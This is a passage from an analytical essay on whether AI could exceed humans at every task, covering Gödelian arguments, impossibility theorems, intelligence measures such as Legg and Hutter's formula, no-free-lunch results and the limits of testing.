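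These reasons don't give people an advantage over machines. A program can also search its output for contradictory statements and withdraw one of them. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that would provisionally accept some unproved statements and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replies that such a machine must still follow definite rules, so it has a Gödel sentence like any other. But a machine that guesses may have accepted a falsehood that nobody has noticed, and a person who isn't sure that the machine is consistent can't be sure that its Gödel sentence is true.

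The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised another difficulty in 1967. A person must understand a system very well to write down its Gödel sentence, and a system with all the abilities of a human mathematician might be too complicated for anyone to understand. People might then be machines whose Gödel sentences they can never find. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. That may be true in principle, but a person's advantage over computers is less impressive if the person needs a computer's help to find the sentence.

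Another reply applies Lucas's method to Lucas himself. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", without claiming that people are machines. His counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it and it is true, he is inconsistent. If he stays consistent by not asserting it, the sentence is true and he can't say so. Everybody else can assert it without difficulty. Lucas therefore has a limitation much like the one he finds in machines, but nobody would conclude from this that other people are cleverer than he is.

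Maguire and colleagues describe a related advantage that people seem to have. Turing defined the complete list of programs that halt, which no program can compute. People understand this definition, but Maguire and colleagues argue that no Turing machine could ever "know" that the list exists. Whether they are right depends on what knowing means. A proof-checking program can verify a fully written-out version of Turing's proof, so a machine can establish that no program solves the halting problem. If knowing requires some further inner grasp of the proof, the argument raises the same question as Searle's Chinese room and doesn't imply any difference in performance. Maguire and colleagues themselves conclude that nobody can prove that people are ultimately superior to machines.

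### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A more recent theorem avoids claiming that people know themselves to be consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
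- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. Their reasons could be a proof, test results or a mixture of the two.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a case, the system has some chance greater than zero of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan's Theorem 1.5 states that no human-level reasoning system can be both accurate and trusted by some group. A system can have any two of these three properties. They prove the theorem for three kinds of task: checking programs, planning, and finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network.

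For checking programs, they give an explicit case that people can solve and the system can't. Call a program well-behaved if it always stops. The AI system, A, reads a program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose for simplicity that A always gives an answer, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan then write a short program, Gödel_program, that runs A on Gödel_program itself. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops for ever. Otherwise it stops at once. There are three possibilities:

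| A's answer | What Gödel_program does | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|
| "well-behaved" | loops for ever | no |
| "not well-behaved" | stops | no |
| "don't know" | stops | A has made no claim |

If A is accurate, it must answer "don't know". Ana, who trusts A, can work this out without running anything, and can therefore prove that Gödel_program is well-behaved. A can't answer "well-behaved" because doing so would make that answer false, but Ana can because the program doesn't depend on what she says.

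In this simple version, Ana could also run the program and watch it stop. The full proof rules this out, and it also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never answer. In the full proof, the program takes as input any program P together with a record of a run of A on P. If the record is genuine and ends with A judging P to be well-behaved, the program runs P on that same input and adds the word "Not" to the result. Otherwise it stops. The program always stops if A is accurate, but watching it run could never show this, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. If there were a genuine record of A judging this very program to be well-behaved, then the program, given itself and that record as input, would have to produce an output different from its own output, which is impossible.

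Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, they construct a program that runs past the limit, and a person who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. The limitation therefore doesn't depend on programs that run forever.

If Ana stops trusting A, she loses the premise of her short proof, even if A is accurate and Gödel_program is therefore well-behaved. The theorem would then allow A to be both accurate and human-level, as long as nobody assumed that it was accurate. Oddly, A may then stop being a human-level reasoning system when Ana starts to trust it, although nothing about A has changed. A sceptic could object that Ana has proved only "if A is accurate, the program is well-behaved", just as Lucas proved only "if S is consistent, G is true". Panigrahy and Sharan avoid claiming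 that people have any special insight, but they do so by letting people count an assumption as part of a proof.

If A gives up accuracy, it may answer "well-behaved" about a program that then loops for ever. If Ana still trusts A, she will wrongly conclude that the program stops. Turing saw that intelligence might require a willingness to make mistakes. In a 1948 report that Maguire and colleagues quote, he said that a machine that must never give a wrong result will sometimes give no result.

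Milder standards of accuracy don't avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a randomized system that always finishes but may abstain. If it answers "halts" with some probability above zero, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of that probability, and likewise for "does not halt". They write a program that runs the system many times on the program's own code to estimate how often it answers "halts". The program loops forever if the estimate is above one half and halts if it is below. Any answer would violate the accuracy requirement, so the system must always abstain, even though the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

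Building an improved system, A′, that handles the original Gödel_program correctly doesn't help either, because someone can write a new Gödel_program for A′. But the theorem doesn't stop A′, or any other program that assumes A is accurate, from proving exactly what Ana proved. Other machines therefore get the same advantage that people have over the one system they trust.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, because one unsolved case is enough to fail it, as with the universal claim. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. Such a system could reach Level 5 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, which requires outperforming everyone on most tasks.

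### A task that anyone can turn against anyone

All of these constructions involve a question whose right answer depends on the system's own answer. In the simplest version, the task is to give the opposite of system A's yes-or-no answer. A can't succeed, because whichever answer it gives, the right answer is the other one. Ana can succeed by looking at A's answer and giving the opposite, and so can a one-line program that swaps "yes" and "no".

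The roles are easy to reverse. If the task is to give an answer other than Ana's, Ana always fails, and A succeeds once someone shows it her answer. Neither result shows who is more able. Counting such tasks would make the comparison trivial, as would counting tasks with "as a human being" added.

A fair comparison would give the person and the machine the same task on the same terms. If each must give an answer different from its own, both fail. If each must give an answer different from its opponent's, whoever sees the other's answer first wins. The apparent difference in ability therefore comes from who can see the other's answer.

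Gödel_program is less artificial in one respect, because whether it stops is a definite fact that Ana can work out without seeing A's answer. But A fails for the same reason as before, because the program reacts to A's answers, not Ana's. Someone could write a program that reacted to Ana's answers if a machine could emulate her brain, which the argument from the brain assumes is possible. If Ana never made a mistake, she would have to say "don't know" when asked whether that program stops, and Ben, who trusted her, could prove that it does.

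### A game in which a person reads the AI's strategy

The economist Mehmet Ismail also gives the human player a view of what the machine will do. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that a "superhuman" general AI can't exist under three assumptions. By his definition, a superhuman AI must meet three conditions when it plays two-person games against a representative human:

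- It outperforms the human in at least one game.
- The human never outperforms it in any game.
- In every game, human experts judge that its strategy is not below average for a population of human players.

In each contest the two players swap roles, so neither gains from moving first. Ismail makes three assumptions about the human player. *Access* means she can read the AI's source code, and so knows its strategy. *Rationality* means she chooses the best reply to that strategy. *Freedom of the Mind* means the AI can't copy her brain to predict what she will do.

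The proof uses the centipede game. Two players take turns, and at each turn a player can stop the game or let it continue. The total money grows as the game continues, but the player who stops gets the better share. The last player to move does best by stopping. The other player can foresee this, so he does best by stopping one move earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every move back to the first. If both players reason this way, the first one stops immediately and both get very little.

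In experiments, however, people playing a long game of this kind overwhelmingly let it continue at their first opportunity, and they earn much more as a result. An AI that nearly always stopped at once would therefore play worse than the average person. Ismail calculates that in a ten-move game, an AI that stops immediately more than 75% of the time can expect a payoff of less than 4.5 at best, below the 5 he treats as good enough. To satisfy the experts, the AI has to let the game continue at least a quarter of the time. The human reads its code, finds out when it plans to stop, chooses her moves accordingly, and ends up with more money, so the AI isn't superhuman.

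Ismail explains that a superhuman AI remains possible if any one of the three assumptions fails. Without access to the AI's strategy, the human has to guess it and may guess wrong. Without rationality, she may choose badly even when she knows what the AI will do. If the AI can copy her brain, it may be able to outguess her. Ismail therefore recommends that governments strictly regulate digital copies of human brains and make AI research widely accessible.

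The condition about human experts is just as necessary. An AI that always stopped at the first opportunity would earn little, but after the players swapped roles, a human playing against it could at best earn the same. She would not have outperformed it, so this game would not show that the AI falls short. The AI is disqualified only by a judgement that it should do as well as ordinary people do with each other. That judgement is reasonable, but it makes the theorem depend partly on a human standard.

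The human player has an advantage mainly because Ismail lets her read the AI's code but doesn't let the AI read her mind. Ismail also assumes the player is rational, which would be a strong assumption in most games, since knowing a chess program's code doesn't enable a person to work out how to beat it. But the proof requires the player to find the best reply only in the centipede game, where that is fairly easy.

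### Learning human behaviour from examples

Another theorem concerns how people might make a human-like AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thought may be a kind of computation, in which case a suitable program exists, but argues that no one can find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, below some maximum size, that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance would. A small chance of finding one is enough, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast as the situations get more complex.

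The Ingenia Theorem states that this task is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with the size of the case that large cases take an astronomical amount of time, even if a computer can solve small ones. The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, someone receives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and must say whether some small program predicts every answer or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

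Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the examples several times and testing the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program did noticeably better than chance, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously.

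Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr Ingenia's examples come from *human behaviour*. But to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, her method would have to work on any examples that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is much more regular than those examples have to be. Chess players, for example, make legal moves. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange examples that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

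Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces "human-like behaviour" with "recognising ImageNet pictures", where ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether programs can recognise objects. The proof would then show that no program could learn to recognise the pictures in a realistic time, but programs have learned to do so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

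The 2012 program succeeded partly because its design suited natural images. An engineer who knows something about a problem can build that knowledge into the learning method, so it doesn't have to search blindly. No one has proved or ruled out that a suitable design exists for human behaviour in general.

Repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. A defender might point out that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results no method could learn to predict. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key. But this limit applies to people as well as machines, and it has little bearing on whether a machine could learn to hold a conversation or repair a sink. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have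 shown that human behaviour is easy to learn.

His objection is convincing. Even a repaired theorem would not settle the universal claim, because it would concern only one way of making an AI. It would also concern *human-like* behaviour, and chess programs already beat people without playing like them.

### Which of the limits apply only to machines?

The halting problem limits people as well as machines. No one has a method that works for every program, and Turing designed his abstract machine to capture what a person can do by following rules. In the 1948 report, he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. People can try to go beyond fixed rules by inventing new methods, but a new method may not work on the next program. Limits on proof also apply to people. If human mathematics rests on a consistent set of axioms that a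 person could write down, there are arithmetical truths that nobody can prove from them.

Lucas and Penrose need people to differ from machines in this respect, so their argument depends on the disputed premise that people can know their own reasoning to be consistent, or at least recognise the truth of a Gödel sentence for any system that matches their reasoning. Ismail's theorem assumes that a free and rational human can read the AI's code while the AI can't read her mind, and that experts set a minimum standard of play. The intractability argument depends on the unproven premise that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest examples a computer can generate.

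Only the theorem about accurate and trusted systems and the simple task of contradicting A put a limit on a machine that doesn't apply in the same way to the people it faces. Each of these limits applies only to one named machine. A second machine can contradict A as easily as Ana can, and it can use the assumption that A is accurate just as she does. None of these results identifies a task that people can do but every machine must fail.

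If the comparison includes self-referential tasks, which depend on the contestant's own answer, then for any given system a critic can still construct a task that the system fails and somebody else can do. This refutes the literal claim that AI could exceed people at every task. A critic can do the same to any person whose answers a program can predict. If the comparison excludes self-referential tasks, as it excludes tasks that require a human being, these theorems give no reason to think a machine couldn't exceed people at all the others.

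## Can abilities be added up to rank machines against people?

Someone may want to say that an AI is more intelligent than a person overall, even though it does better at some tasks and worse at others. To justify this, they have to combine its results on different tasks into one score, which means deciding how much each task counts. Suppose an AI and a man called Dan both take a mathematics test and a cooking test, each marked out of ten.

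| | Mathematics | Cooking | Average with equal weights | Average with 30% for mathematics, 70% for cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Dan | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The AI is ahead with equal weights, but Dan is ahead if cooking counts for 70% of the total, even though neither one's abilities have changed. They tie when mathematics counts for three-sevenths of the total, or about 43%.

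The marking scheme can also favour one side without anyone noticing. If the examiner marks cooking out of 20 instead of ten, its weight doubles. The AI then gets 6 for cooking and Dan gets 12, so Dan has the higher plain average, 8.5 to 7.5. An examiner who wants to penalise serious weaknesses could instead multiply each contestant's two original marks, and Dan would win by 30 to 27.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

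None of this would matter much if intelligence were a single quantity, like height. Either Dan or the AI would have more of it, and a good test would show which. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence. People who accept it picture a line from chess programs and other narrow systems, through AGI at about the human level, to superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a machine that matches one human, then all of humanity combined, and then goes far beyond. Forecasts that machine intelligence will grow exponentially also depend on such a line, because a graph of that growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

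In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. If it were, he argued, people could rank animals such as parrots, squirrels, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence, but nobody has scientific evidence for such a ranking. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but its mind is weaker in other ways. He concluded that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

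That conclusion goes too far, because a mind that outdid every human at every one of those abilities would be smarter than humans in a clear sense, however many abilities there were. Kelly also argues that nobody will build such a mind, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything can't match specialised ones. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. But a general system could be worse than specialised machines and still better than people. For example, it might play chess worse than the best chess program and still beat every grandmaster.

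Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case. They object first to using human-level intelligence as a mark on the scale. The mark shifts, as it did with chess, and it is vague because nobody has settled how to weigh one mixture of strengths and weaknesses against another. It is also hard to justify, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody makes them the standard. A standard based on what humans do well also leaves out human weaknesses, such as a very limited working memory.

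Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weighting applies to any standard, whether or not it is based on humans. Somebody could list every kind of mental task, choose weights, measure a system on each task and report that its intelligence is 3.56. Somebody else could use a different, equally plausible method and get a very different number. They think any choice between the two would be arbitrary.

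People who do well on IQ tests may also tend to be good at many other things, and a defender of the single scale might take this as evidence of a common ability. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that any such correlation holds within one species. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, and it doesn't follow that they could run a shop.

These arguments show that no exact score is uniquely correct, but not that every overall comparison is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure. If everyone agreed that mathematics should count for at least half, the AI would beat Dan under every weighting still in dispute. An overall ranking is fairly safe when one side wins under every weighting that anybody would defend, and arbitrary when the winner depends on which of those weightings is used.

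### A formula for intelligence

Some researchers have tried to fix the weights mathematically, without relying on human preferences. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether it is a program or a person pressing keys. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. Their formula is:

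Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
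- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An IQ test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Examiners count 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

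The formula puts some simple agents in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns high rewards only at chess, which the formula gives little weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can learn something in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. They suggest people might not do especially well compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in processing signals from the human senses.

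Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Testers would have to estimate a score from a sample. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen letters of text, and few human jobs are that simple, so skill at a real job would add almost nothing directly to the score.

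### The choice of reference machine

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats this formula as one of a large family of intelligence measures. Any set of non-negative weights gives another. Legg and Hutter's weights seem less arbitrary than most because they come from the theory of computation, which isn't specific to any culture or species. But a program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so K depends on the reference machine.

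The AI and Dan illustrate the effect. Converted to rewards between 0 and 1, the AI's marks are 0.9 in mathematics and 0.3 in cooking, and Dan's are 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose that on one reference machine the shortest program takes 2 bits for the mathematics test and 4 for the cooking test, and that on another machine the lengths are swapped. Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length affects the ranking.

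| | Mathematics 2 bits, cooking 4 bits | Mathematics 4 bits, cooking 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| Dan | 0.163 | 0.181 |

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change a ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

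Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They considered AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Suppose that only the first action matters in some environment. An agent that does what AIXI would do gets no reward from then on, and any other agent gets the maximum reward forever. If the measure uses a different reference machine, one that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum.

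Leike and Hutter agree that some of the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found an accepted definition of a natural one. A rule could allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but somebody would then have to choose the standard machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a neutral choice by comparing how easily machines can imitate one another, and found that this method couldn't produce one. The theorems show that mathematics alone doesn't determine the ranking, because it depends on which machine somebody chooses, though they don't show that the ranking of Dan and a present-day AI would change from one ordinary reference machine to another.

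In later work with Genewein and colleagues, Legg and Hutter still describe progress in AI as movement along a "continuum of machine intelligence" towards a theoretical endpoint, Universal AI. But their definition of superintelligence requires a system to do better than groups of experts on virtually all tasks, so it doesn't need a single score.

### Averages over every possible problem

The no-free-lunch theorems show why giving every possible problem the same weight is useless for ranking, even if it seems fair. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved that, under certain conditions, all methods of search and optimisation do equally well on average over all possible problems. Similar theorems apply to learning from examples.

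For example, suppose the sky is either blue or green on each of three days, so there are eight possible sequences. Two forecasters see the first two days. One always predicts that the third day will match the second, and the other always predicts that it won't. Each is right in four of the eight sequences. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that if all sequences were equally likely, then even after 1,000 years of blue skies, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. By this kind of average, no AI could exceed people, because both would do only as well as a coin toss.

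The usual reply is that the problems people face aren't a uniform sample of all possible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), says that the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. This reply is convincing, and it explains how one forecaster can really be better than another. But it doesn't settle how much each real task should count. How often a task comes up is a poor guide to its importance. People tie their shoes far more often than they deliver babies, for example, but delivering a baby matters more.

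Yampolskiy thinks machines may already be ahead on average. One person can learn only a small share of all fields, whereas an AI can in principle combine many programs. In 2020, separate machines could translate between hundreds of languages and win most games. He wrote that an agent combining all such abilities would on average outperform any person across all possible problem domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. He called this result "somewhat controversial".

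Yampolskiy gives no scores or weights, and the average depends heavily on how one counts tasks. A hundred languages make 9,900 pairs if each direction counts separately, so counting every pair as a task gives the machine thousands of wins over any human translator. He also lists things that no unaided person can do, such as telling whether someone smokes from a picture of their retina. Each such task increases the machine's lead.

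Yampolskiy adds that an AI able to choose among many algorithms isn't subject to the no-free-lunch theorems. This is wrong if every possible problem counts equally, because a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. A forecaster who predicts "same" after some pairs of days and "different" after others is still right four times out of eight. Choosing helps only when something about the problem indicates which algorithm suits it. That is often true of real problems, but then the average no longer covers every possible problem.

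### Ranking by speed of learning

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) would stop ranking systems by what they can already do. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, because the range of possible skills is practically unlimited and they consider it hopeless to test each one.

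They reject AGI partly because they don't think human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since computers play far better. LeCun has also described a thought experiment in which someone cuts the nerve fibres that run from the eyes to the brain, about a million from each eye, and reconnects them in a random order. He is sure that the patient would never learn to see as well as other people, even if this happened in infancy.

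Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that brains are general because they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis and Musk may be right about an idealised brain, but the universal claim compares machines with real people.

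Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue for specialisation. They think an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either, unless it works internally like a collection of specialists. Like Kelly's trade-offs, this argument compares machines with machines and gives no reason to expect a person to beat a machine at either task.

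Measuring the speed of learning doesn't remove the need for weights. Suppose an AI learns a new card game in a minute but takes a year to learn to fold laundry, while Dan learns each in an hour. To say who learns faster overall, somebody has to decide how much each skill matters. Goldfeder and colleagues count a task beyond human ability only if it has "utility", but leave others to define that term. They are also inconsistent about which human tasks count. Their abstract covers anything "important" that people can do, while their formal definition covers any task at all. If only important tasks count, somebody has to decide which ones are important, which again means weighting them.

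### What counts as one task?

Dominance doesn't depend on weights, but it does depend on how people divide activities into tasks. If an examiner merged the original mathematics and cooking tests into one and used the plain average, the AI would win that single test, 6 to 5.5. The merged test contains a hidden choice of weights. Splitting a test can remove dominance. Suppose the AI raises its cooking mark from 3 to 6, so that it ties with Dan in cooking and dominates him overall. If the examiner then marks baking and frying separately, the AI might get 8 and 4 while Dan gets 6 and 6. The AI would no longer dominate Dan, because he scores higher in frying.

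An AI that dominates on a finely divided list of tasks will still dominate if someone merges tasks by averaging their marks, but the reverse isn't true, so a finer list is a stricter test. The dividing has to stop at some point, though, because if every game of chess counted as a separate task, a weak player who once beat a champion by luck would count as better than the champion at one task.

A list can also include too much. Leike and Hutter proved that if it contains every computable environment, no agent dominates any other, meaning that none does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If a brilliant agent does better than a lazy one in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. Another environment on the list leads both agents to that point, then gives the maximum reward to any agent that acts as the lazy one does and nothing to any other,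 so the brilliant agent does worse there. As with Gödel_program, someone has to design this environment with a particular contestant in mind.

A useful claim of dominance therefore needs a list of environments that leaves out those nobody cares about, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero. But making a list requires much less agreement than choosing exact weights. Two people who disagree about whether cooking matters more than mathematics may still agree that both belong on the list.

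### The uneven profile of AI in 2026

In 2026 the strongest AI systems can do some things that no human expert could do in the same time. Genewein and colleagues give several examples besides the proof about fluid flow. AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. AI also translated a software project of about 500,000 lines from one programming language into another in under two weeks, a rate of more than 35,000 lines a day, which is more than a programmer could carefully read.

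Other results are more tentative. Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, and "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. They also note that today's systems can do some tasks only at very high cost.

The software translation is also evidence against a claim by Goldfeder and colleagues, who wrote in February 2026 that the errors of language models grow exponentially with the length of the output. LeCun had earlier given a formula for this: the chance that an output is still correct after *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the chance of an error at each step. If *e* is 1%, the output has a 37% chance of being correct after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. But the formula assumes that nobody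 corrects mistakes, and a system that tests its work and repairs what fails can finish a much longer job.

There is less evidence on what AI does worse than ordinary people. In February 2026 Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems struggle with many things that people do effortlessly, such as reliably interpreting everyday visual scenes and doing tasks that require manual dexterity. They gave no measurements, and AI changes quickly, so the gap may have narrowed in the eight months since. Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about general robotics out of their work, although they expect the ways AI can interact with the world to matter greatly.

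The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern decades ago, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. He pictured human abilities as a landscape and the progress of computers as a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Goldfeder and colleagues explain the pattern by evolution. People had to move through the physical world to survive, so they evolved to be very good at it and don't notice how hard it is. Chess never mattered for survival, so people play it badly and computers overtook them easily.

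AI can also perform unevenly within a single task. A usually reliable image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in a way no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They are right that one strange error is weak evidence about a system's overall ability. But it matters more for the claim that AI exceeds people at every task, which is false if people reliably recognise the strawberry and the AI doesn't.

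If AI systems are still worse than ordinary people at skilled manual work, neither side dominates the other. The best systems may rank above human experts if mathematics and software get most of the weight, and below an average adult if manual work does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI systems and brains work so differently. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from the unevenness, because an AI with 10 in mathematics and 7 in cooking would still be uneven and would beat Dan at both.

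## What can a limited number of tests show about every task?

The claim that an AI exceeds people at every task covers more tasks than anyone could test. Theorems about programs show that some systems would lead a tester to the wrong conclusion however carefully she tested them, even if she could read their code. She can still collect strong evidence, but its strength depends heavily on how she chooses the tasks.

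### The black-box proof

A black box is a system that somebody can question but not open. Maguire and colleagues prove that no observer can reliably tell, from a finite number of questions, whether a black box answers every question correctly. In their proof there are infinitely many possible questions, each has a yes-or-no answer, and the box always gives the same answer to the same question. The observer may choose each question in the light of the earlier answers, but she must stop at some point and either accept the box as always right or reject it. The proof has five steps:

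1. If the observer rejects every box, she is wrong about the one that answers everything correctly.
2. Otherwise there is some box, G, that she accepts after a finite number of questions. If G ever gives a wrong answer, she is wrong about G.
3. If G is always right, choose a question that she didn't put to it. There must be one, because she asked only finitely many.
4. Imagine another box, F, that answers exactly as G does except on that one question, which it gets wrong.
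5. When the observer tests F, she asks the same opening question as before and gets the same answer, so her next question is the same too, and so on to the end. She never reaches the question that F gets wrong, so she accepts F and is mistaken.

Suppose Ana tests whether a box can tell even numbers from odd ones by trying a million numbers. A box that is wrong only on numbers she didn't try will pass. The same limit applies to testing a device that could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Maguire and colleagues note that such a device's answers could never prove that it can solve the problem, because an ordinary program can give the same answers for any finite length of time, for example by storing them in advance.

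The proof requires infinitely many possible questions. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so Ana could check a program's move in every one. The proof also requires that F be built to fool one particular observer after she has settled on her method of questioning. Nothing in the proof suggests that boxes like F are common, or that one would often fool an observer who picked her questions at random.

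Maguire and colleagues' conclusion that the question of whether a machine can match human intelligence has no use in practice goes further than the proof supports. By the same reasoning, nobody could establish that Ana can multiply, since her next answer might be wrong, yet a school can reasonably give her a mathematics prize. Maguire and colleagues accept a few pages later that, although a student may have been lucky or have cheated, a well-made test can still give very high confidence that she would have answered other questions correctly.

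### Reading the program

A tester who can read a system's program has more to go on than its answers, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what she can learn from it. The theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

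*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the theorem to AI. The paper mainly argues that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm people, but it adds that the same is true of whether a program displays superintelligence. People may therefore not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

This follows from the halting problem. Suppose someone had a procedure for deciding whether any given program is superintelligent, and that at least one superintelligent program, S, exists. To find out whether some other program T ever stops, they could write a combined program that runs T and then behaves like S. If T stops, the combined program is superintelligent, but if T runs forever, the combined program never does anything. They could therefore use the procedure to find out whether T stops, and Turing proved that no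 procedure can do this for every T.

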